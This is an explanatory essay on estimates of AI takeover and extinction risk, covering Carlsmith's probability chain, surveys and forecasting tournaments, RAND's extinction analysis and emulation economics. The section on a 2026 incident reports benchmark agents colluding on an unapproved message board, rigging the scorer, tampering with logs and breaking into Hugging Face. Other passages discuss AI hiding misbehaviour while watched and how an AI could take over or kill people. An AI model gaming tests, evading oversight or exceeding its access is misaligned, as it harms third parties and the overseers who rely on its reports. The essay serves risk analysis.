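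Now that companies sell AI agents, a reader might treat the first two rows as certain, but the other rows should probably change too. Leaving them alone would give 9.9%. Carlsmith's 40% for the alignment step allowed for the progress researchers might make in fifty years, and they would have much less time if the systems arrived decades before 2070.

He also said his numbers were unstable. When he put the lowest and highest values he found plausible into every row, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

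### The chain doesn't require a fast takeover

None of Carlsmith's steps requires speed or a small number of AI systems. He says he is less focused than other writers on very rapid progress, self-improving AI, or a single actor that comes to dominate the world. The trillion dollars of damage and the growth in power that follows are both totals across all the systems involved. Thousands of AI systems from twenty companies, gaining a little more control each year until 2069, would meet every condition in the table.

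Carlsmith's 5% therefore doesn't contradict Robin Hanson's "much less than one percent", which was an estimate for a single project suddenly outgrowing everyone else. Nearly all such takeovers would count towards Carlsmith's total if they happened before 2070, but he never estimated what share of the total they make up.

The speed of AI progress affects how likely some of the steps are. Carlsmith points out that rapid progress would give people less time to learn from accidents and would magnify a short lead. So someone who expects an explosion in AI capability should put the chance of disempowerment above 40%, while someone who expects decades of gradual improvement might put it lower.

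It would be a mistake to multiply Hanson's 1% by Carlsmith's 5% and conclude that the chance of destruction by a fast takeover is 0.05%. Carlsmith's figure already includes the chance that nobody builds powerful AI, and the chance that people contain it. For a project that has already outgrown the world, only his later steps are relevant, and they need adjusting. Suppose we keep his 40% and 65% for the AI having the wrong goals and acting on them, raise the chance of success to 90% because the AI is already stronger than everyone else, and keep his 95% for the final step. Then

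P(destruction, given the lead) = 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

This conversion is rough because Carlsmith's 65% accounts for the smaller accidents he expected to come first, which a sudden takeover might skip. Still, it suggests that someone with his 2021 views would give humanity better than even odds of surviving a project that pulled far ahead. If the chance of such a lead is 5%, the chance that it happens and humanity is destroyed is about 1.1%.

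### How multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct as mathematics. The errors come from the numbers people put in, and Carlsmith discusses several of them.

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, a dangerous system gets loose with probability 80%, and once loose it defeats us with probability 80%. If it is easy, both probabilities are 10%. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a probability of 45%, and 45% × 45% is about 20%. But the probability that both steps happen is the average of 64% and 1%, or 32.5%. A system getting loose is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the probability that it then defeats us should rise from 45% to 72%. Someone who leaves it at 45% will get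 an estimate that is much too low.

The number of steps can distort the answer as well. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, but if we split each step in two and give every half 90%, the total drops to 28%, although the events are the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith tried to guard against it by rewriting his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He admits that this isn't much of a test, because he was already used to his original six steps.

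A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity when there is little money in it, and systems less capable than those described in the first row might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two.

All of these push the estimate down, whereas leaving out steps pushes it up. For example, the argument that we will all die because AI will be cleverer than us and have the wrong goals leaves out two steps. The AI would have to decide that a takeover is worth the risk, and then overcome the people and other AI systems that would fight back. If those steps together have a one in four chance of happening, the estimate is four times too high. Carlsmith similarly defends his method by arguing that forecasting the conclusion directly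 may only hide the steps, and that some disasters do need many things to go wrong.

He had two more general doubts about his result. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, often in ways nobody discussed at the time. And most of the people he talked to about AI risk already worried about it.

### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, used Carlsmith's chain of steps to get a much lower estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for an essay contest on the future of AI, he looked for published models that gave a probability for every step to catastrophe. He found eleven, but ten were reviews of Carlsmith that kept the same steps and changed the probabilities.

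Bates then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. He asked them to assume that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he dropped the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately order the AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe.

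Bates thought this figure ignored how uncertain the answers were. To include the uncertainty, he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies them. Bates generated 5,000 simulated forecasts this way.

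More than half of the forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about one in twenty put it at 50% or higher. The forecasts cluster at the low end because each one multiplies the probabilities of several steps, so a single low probability makes the result low. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step can't raise that, even at 100%.

Bates's best estimate, 1.6%, comes from the geometric mean of the odds of all these forecasts. To calculate it, we convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the 5,000th root, and convert the result back to a probability. Very small probabilities pull this kind of average down a lot. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is about 9.7%.

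The choice of average makes a sixfold difference, and readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Bates had chosen the wrong one. One pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. These worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total risk, so the total must be higher than 1.6%.

Bates answered with the example of a house whose wiring is of unknown quality. If an electrician called Smith did the wiring, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and otherwise the chance is 1%. If Smith wired one house in five, the overall chance of a fire is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1%, or 10.8%, and an insurer who charged for the geometric mean, about 2.5%, would soon go bankrupt. But no house actually has a 10.8% risk, so an owner would do better to find out who did the wiring than to take moderate precautions.

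If Bates's simulation accurately represented what we know, the chance of catastrophe would be 9.7%, as his critics say. But Bates is right that this single figure leaves out something important. If the risk were 9.7% in every case, the same precautions would be appropriate in all of them. If instead the risk is below 3% in some worlds and above 50% in others, it is very valuable to learn which kind we live in.

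However, the simulation takes each answer from a different person, which assumes that the steps are independent and breaks up the views of people who are pessimistic about every step for a consistent reason. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. The result also depends heavily on a few respondents. Only ten of the 42 gave any step a probability below 10%, and one person did so four times. When Bates reran the simulation without the most extreme answers, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

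Bates also asked people directly for their overall probability, and their answers averaged 23.2%. When he multiplied each person's own estimates for the six separate steps, without any simulation, and averaged the results in the same way, he got about 2.3%. So the same people's direct answers were roughly ten times as high. Some of them may have had other routes to disaster in mind, and the few very low answers pull the second figure down a long way. But the gap is large enough that it is worth asking how somebody arrived at a probability before comparing it with anyone else's.

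Bates found that whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over separated the safe worlds from the dangerous ones better than almost any other step. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave the AI a 76% chance of succeeding at that step, compared with 57% among all respondents. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two groups' totals.

### What happened at Hugging Face

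In July 2026 a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation. Earlier discussions could only imagine unauthorised action by AI agents on this scale. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI and then reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

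OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports totals of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents in the attack itself. It adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the records of what the agents did were partly unreliable.

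This is real evidence about attempts. Carlsmith had listed coordination between copies as one advantage AI systems might have over human groups, and here hundreds of agents divided up a long project without anyone telling them to. They also broke into another company's computers, which their makers didn't want. However, a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

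The July attack is much weaker evidence about world takeover. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An agent pursuing a high test score may do a lot of damage on the way, but it has no obvious reason to govern anybody afterwards. The attack fell far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step, and the agents had to beat one company's security, not governments and armies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents did some of this for a few days, in pursuit of a narrow goal.

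How much the incident should change an estimate of takeover risk depends on how likely such an incident would be in a world with no takeover. Suppose someone started with a 5% chance of takeover, and thought an incident like this was 90% likely in worlds heading for a takeover and 60% likely in all others. Their estimate should rise to about 7%. It would rise further if they had expected no such incidents in safe worlds, and could even fall if they thought avoiding a takeover would depend on an early scare.

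One of the investigators was more alarmed. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Carlsmith had described one way the warnings could stop. A system with long-term goals may behave well as long as it expects people to catch and correct bad behavior, so a more capable generation of AI might be more dangerous yet cause fewer visible incidents. If so, a few quiet years after July 2026 would be poor evidence of safety.

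### Could an AI kill everyone?

Killing every human being is harder than it sounds. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could do it, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the team, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it.

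Vermeer's team thought that some people would survive the explosions, fallout and cold of a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The world doesn't have enough warheads to irradiate all its farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. To leave only 3,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill about 99.99996% of people. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves when the deaths began.

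Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. An AI would have to do this without international monitors noticing.

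The team concluded that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it adopted extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and kept running after the people who maintain it were dead. Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own.

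The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, disputes RAND's starting point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that an AI would first take control and might then have billions of years to kill everyone. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons for an invented reason.

This is a good objection when we estimate the last probability in the chain, because that probability assumes a successful takeover. The obstacles RAND describes mostly apply to an AI working in secret against governments that still function. After a takeover, there would be no monitors to evade, and isolated communities could survive only until the AI targeted them. But to destroy humanity, the AI would still need to be able to keep running without people. If it relied on human workers for its power stations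 and chip factories, it would have a strong reason to keep many of us alive, at least until it had robots to replace them.

### Would it want to?

RAND's study leaves open whether an AI in control of the world would have any reason to exterminate us. Carlsmith says it might harm people because they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, even if it didn't hate them or want the atoms in their bodies. The threat to its plans would be a weaker reason after a takeover, because people who have permanently lost power are no longer much of a threat.

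Competition for resources could continue, but keeping people alive would take few resources. All the energy that humanity uses is roughly one ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so an AI that cared about us even slightly could leave us that much and lose very little. Carlsmith mentions that its developers might also have trained it never to hurt people directly, even though they failed to stop it from seeking power. It might gain power peacefully, by selling services that people want, or end up in a compromise in which humans keep some of the power. Carlsmith doubts that such a compromise would last, since an AI with long-term goals would keep looking for ways to gain more.

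An AI that didn't care about us might destroy us without intending to. Carlsmith's list of ways AI could cause human extinction includes indifference to the food, water, air and climate that people need. A machine economy that grew until it covered the farmland or overheated the planet would kill us, even if it gained nothing from our deaths.

Humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, as Carlsmith does, because people could lose all their power and still have a future worth something. Carlsmith thought such a future unlikely and put the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, though he said he hadn't considered the question at length. Some people are more hopeful because they expect very intelligent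 minds to arrive at similar and decent goals, or think that a world full of happy machines would be valuable in itself. Carlsmith rejects the idea that a clever enough AI would come to want what is right simply because it is right. He notes that a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

The chance of extinction could therefore be much lower than the chance of catastrophe. If an AI that disempowered humanity had a one in three chance of killing everyone, Carlsmith's original numbers would imply a 1.8% chance of extinction by 2070, compared with his 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. His 5.1% excludes futures in which people knowingly choose to share power with AI, because he counts only unintended disempowerment.

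## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments say, and how well have they done?

Carlsmith's 5% is one person's estimate, built from a chain of steps. Other researchers have asked groups of people directly for the final probability. The groups' median answers range from 0.38% to 10%, partly because the questions describe different disasters.

In July 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks guessed how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median of 5% for superintelligent AI killing everyone and 19% for human extinction from any cause. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The survey was informal, the respondents had all come to a conference about catastrophes, and Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

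The median probability given for AI killing at least a billion people was 5%, the same as for AI causing extinction. For engineered pandemics the median fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 2% for extinction, and for nuclear war it fell from 10% to 1%. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. If they are right, a forecast of mass death from AI is nearly a forecast of extinction, but not if the last survivors would be very hard to kill, as RAND's Michael Vermeer believes.

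Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median estimate was 5%. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and presented the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

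The Forecasting Research Institute has worked with smaller groups and had them explain their answers. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, included experts on various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*.

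In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a panel called LEAP, whose 339 experts answer new questions roughly every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's views in May and June 2026 on AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Experts answered separately for two scenarios: slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where by 2030 AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

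| Survey | Who answered | Event | By when | Median | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, July 2008 | Conference participants | Superintelligent AI kills everyone | 2100 | 5% | 5% for at least a billion deaths |
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | 89 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 1% for extinction from any cause |
| Persuasion tournament, June–October 2022 | 80 experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | About 6% for extinction from any cause |
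| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | Mean 18.3%; middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | 1% and 5% by 2050 |

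### Did anyone ask about a fast takeover, or about emulations?

No question in the table is specifically about an AI project that starts small and takes over the world within months. The questions also cover disasters that unfold over decades or begin with a government's AI.

Some of the questions would also miss a fast takeover that did happen. Suppose an AI seizes control of the world in 2060, keeps everybody alive and never gives the power back. AI Impacts' question covers this, but the tournament's and LEAP's questions don't, because those require many deaths. If instead an AI releases a virus that kills two billion people, and the rest recover, LEAP's question and the 2008 question about a billion deaths cover it, but the tournament's and AI Impacts' don't.

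None of the questions mentions brain emulations. A machine-learning researcher who answered in 2024 was probably thinking of systems like the ones companies already sell, although a respondent could count emulations as "future AI advances", much as Carl Shulman did when he reported Robin Hanson's views in 2010. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the surveys about the danger of an emulation transition.

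AI Impacts came closest to asking about a fast takeover with its questions on an intelligence explosion. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant answered one of three such questions. The first was how likely this argument is to be about right: once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself, until progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In the 2016 round, researchers judged a more demanding version, in which machines become vastly better than people at every task within two years of first matching them. Their median probability was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%.

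That 10% includes explosions in which the whole industry accelerates together. To estimate the chance of a fast takeover, we need to multiply it by the chance that one small project gets all the benefit and the chance that this project then destroys humanity. If the first is 1 in 10 and the second is the rough 22% from Carlsmith's later steps, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.2%. This assumes that machines eventually match people. The result is close to Hanson's "much less than one percent", but the 1 in 10 is a guess, and the survey has no question that would give a better figure.

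A 2021 survey asked researchers who work on AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several ways it might have happened (discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten, 2021). One was a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world. No scenario was a clear favourite, which fits the view that sudden takeover is only a part of AI risk. However, the scenarios overlapped, and the people who ran the survey advised against relying on the exact shares.

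In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about the next five years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 30.4% found a major threat to humanity "very credible" if AI became able to improve itself. That figure is the share of researchers who chose a label, so it can't be compared with a 30% probability, and those researchers may have had very different probabilities in mind.

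### What a change of wording does

In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of its extinction question to different researchers. The first was about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The second was about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median was 10%, even though it covers only some of the catastrophes in the first version and so can't be more likely. The third limited the first event to the next hundred years, and its median was also 5%.

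Sandberg and Bostrom had warned of two biases that could produce this. People tend to judge an event more likely when someone spells out how it could happen, and when they can easily picture it. "Inability to control" brings a film-like scene to mind more readily than the vaguer "future AI advances". If an estimate doubles when the question includes a mechanism, it can't be precise to within a factor of two.

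The same thing happens with dates. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for automating every *occupation* was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close together, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't fully understand the 56-year gap. The gap matters here because any estimate of disaster "by 2100" depends on how much of the century will have very capable AI.

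Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Under that definition, a severe enough wave of fraud would count, so the experts could be right about all of these risks without humanity coming close to extinction.

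A definition of existential catastrophe can also be too strict. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its tournament with a smaller project in which people who disagreed about AI risk tried to work out why. The project counted an outcome short of extinction as an existential catastrophe only if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years. If an AI took over, ran a booming economy for its own purposes and kept two million people in a reserve, the outcome would not have counted.

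People who quote the number also tend to drop its careful wording. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity at the centre of the 2010 exchange, describing the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". AI Impacts had asked about extinction *or* disempowerment. If one disempowerment in three ended in extinction, as in the last section's example, the 10% would imply about a 3% chance that everyone dies.

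Organisers can misread their own questions. Some questions about the distant future ask forecasters to predict what other people will eventually conclude, since nobody can check the outcome soon. Expecting 30% of a panel to say that progress was rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 30% chance. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its report after an error with this kind of question.

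### Mean, median, and who replies

The December 2024 survey had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, and newspapers can pick either. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites the quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. Ten imaginary researchers show how such a spread separates the two averages:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 80%

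The median is 10% and the mean is 18.2%, close to the real figures. If we remove the researcher who said 80%, the median stays at 10% but the mean drops to 11.3%. That one answer contributes nearly half of the original mean. Whether it should have so much influence depends on why we are averaging. If each of the ten researchers is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct overall probability, for the reason Bates's critics gave. If we want to know what a typical researcher thinks, the median is better.

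The median can also mislead, because people tend to give round numbers. Across all three versions of the question in December 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen well below 10%. This is one reason to be cautious about the median's doubling in a year. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so many researchers near the middle may have moved from one round number to the next.

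Who answers can matter more than either of these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard where the organisers asked the audience almost the same question beforehand. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the median for AI researchers in 2023. The most likely main cause is that worried people go to talks about existential risk, but the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, AI had advanced since 2023, and the audience chose from bands.

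Self-selection also complicates surveys of specialists. Astral Codex Ten recalls a survey from 2012–2014 in which philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. The philosophers' higher estimate may reflect the longer time they had spent on the question, or that many of them had probably taken it up because they were already concerned, or both.

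AI Impacts avoids the worst of this by inviting everyone who has published at certain venues, but most of them don't reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed to the 15% response rate in 2023 and suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI never opened the survey. In the next round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have put the risk at 10% or more, compared with 51% of respondents, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%, and their median estimate would be well under 10%.

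That is close to a worst case, because most people ignore most surveys, whatever the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the people who answered with those who didn't. A known gap in the sample may skew the results the other way. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. Those researchers would know more about the newest systems, but they also have money and careers tied to them.

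Some people decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, by 2050. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. A median can't include the third group's view, so it makes researchers look more willing to give estimates than they are.

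### Four months of argument

The persuasion tournament was meant to improve on this kind of snapshot. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the idea was that experts know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, so their estimates should end up close together if they work in teams, read each other's reasons and compete for prizes. They argued from June to October 2022, but their estimates hardly changed. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

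Four months should have been long enough for the experts to share any decisive fact they knew, and for the superforecasters to explain any plain error they had found in the case for worry. The remaining disagreement was probably about where to start. A superforecaster starts from how often predictions of doom have come true, which gives a very low probability that no single argument can raise by much. An expert on AI risk starts from what a system cleverer than people could do, and considers the record of earlier predictions irrelevant. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had disagreed about the same thing in 2008.

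The smaller 2023 project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. Hardly any of the participants would have defended the average of these two figures, 16.5%.

The split extends beyond extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts across all questions came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who relies on one expert's stated uncertainty will therefore be much too confident.

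Superforecasters do think AI disasters short of extinction are likely. In LEAP's 2026 round, their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. In the tournament, the superforecasters doubted that a disaster could grow until it killed everyone. Some LEAP panellists had similar doubts because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to push governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population.

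### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but the tournament also included questions with much closer dates. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. According to Longterm Wiki, they severely underestimated AI progress.

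An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one miss could be bad luck, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest it was more than that. The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If people weigh the evidence properly, their dates should move later about as often as earlier. These dates moved earlier every time, by 19 years in all. The researchers may have overreacted to chatbots in the last two rounds, but more likely they had underestimated AI progress for years.

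A forecast's score can also depend on a detail of the question's wording. In the 2026 round, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, although the suspension was a big step towards what the panel had been asked to forecast.

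How much should the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress reduce our trust in their 0.38%? It helps to split the estimate in two:

P(extinction by AI) = P(very capable AI in time) × P(extinction, given very capable AI)

The mathematics result is evidence that the superforecasters' first factor was too low. The tournament's organisers also asked them to suppose that AI as capable as people, or as transformative as the industrial revolution, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, their estimated probability of extinction more than quadrupled, to at least 1.5%. So if their only mistake was to expect such AI too late, correcting it would close much of the gap with the experts' 3%, but not all of it, especially as the experts would presumably raise their own figure on the same assumption.

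The second factor is much harder to test. People can learn to forecast test scores by watching the trend and learning from their mistakes, but they can't learn to forecast extinction that way. Skill at forecasting test scores may have little to do with skill at forecasting extinction. Someone who expected the gold medal because he thinks AI will soon cure every disease would have scored well, but might still put the risk of extinction at zero.

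The record on AI progress should still change an estimate of the danger, because forecasters think the danger is greater if progress is rapid. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of mass death by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. If we ignore the scenarios in between, someone who accepts both figures and thinks the rapid scenario is 25% likely should put the total risk at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the surprises since 2022 persuade them that the rapid scenario is 75% likely, the total doubles to 8%. That is a large change to base on evidence about speed, and it depends entirely on the 2% and 10% figures, which no event has yet tested.

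## How could a transition driven by brain emulations end in catastrophe?

Surveys of AI risk hardly cover brain emulations, so the case for worrying about them rests on arguments, most of them economic. These arguments start from four things an employer could do with an emulated worker but not with a human one: copy her after she has learned the job, run her faster on better hardware, save her state at a particular moment, and delete her.

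### How copying lowers wages

Robin Hanson worked out what copying would do to wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), more than twenty years before *The Age of Em*. He imagines an em who is a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would get none of her possessions and would have to earn its own living. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops only when pay for contract law has dropped to the lowest she would accept.

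Suppose 100,000 human lawyers earn $15 billion a year in total from contract work, or $150,000 each. A brain emulation costs $10,000 a year to run and is willing to work for that amount. Suppose also, for simplicity, that clients keep spending $15 billion a year however cheap lawyers become.

| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Left over after an em's running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $150,000 | $140,000 |
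| 300,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,500,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

As long as the last column is above zero, someone can profit by paying for another copy. By the bottom row, clients get fifteen times as much legal work for their money, but a human lawyer who needs $25,000 a year for food and rent can't live on the pay. If the cost of running an em then halves, the wage halves too. Training costs hardly matter, because all the copies share them. A million-dollar education spread over 1.5 million copies costs 67 cents per copy, and Gizmodo quotes Hanson's remark that you could train one em to be a good lawyer and then "make a billion copies".

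Wages would fall even if most ems refused to make copies of themselves. One willing lawyer would be enough to supply the copies, and Hanson expected a large share of all contract lawyers to be copies of that one person. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarises the later version in *The Age of Em*, where about a thousand "clans", each copied from one human, dominate the em world. The economics site Econlib reprints the book's prediction that wages would fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware".

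Pay could fall more slowly, or by less, than in the table. Early ems would lack bodies, and a large family of copies might think too much alike for creative work. A family might also limit its own numbers to keep its price up. Governments could restrict copying, and Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI in general, which holds only if production depends on something scarce that investment can't quickly expand, such as land. In the table, that scarce thing is the fixed $15 billion. If demand for legal work had grown as fast as the number of lawyers, their pay wouldn't have dropped.

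Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which human wages first rise, because machines make people more productive at the jobs they still do. Wages can fall later, when machines take over most of those jobs, and workers might see no sign of this in their own pay beforehand.

### What would humans live on?

People who own shares or land could do very well from the transition. Gizmodo reports Hanson's suggestion that an em economy might double every month. At that rate, $1,000 invested in the whole economy would grow to about $4 million in a year. If investors' money grew at only half that rate, doubling every two months, they would still have $64,000. But someone with no savings, whose job no longer pays the rent, could starve in the same year.

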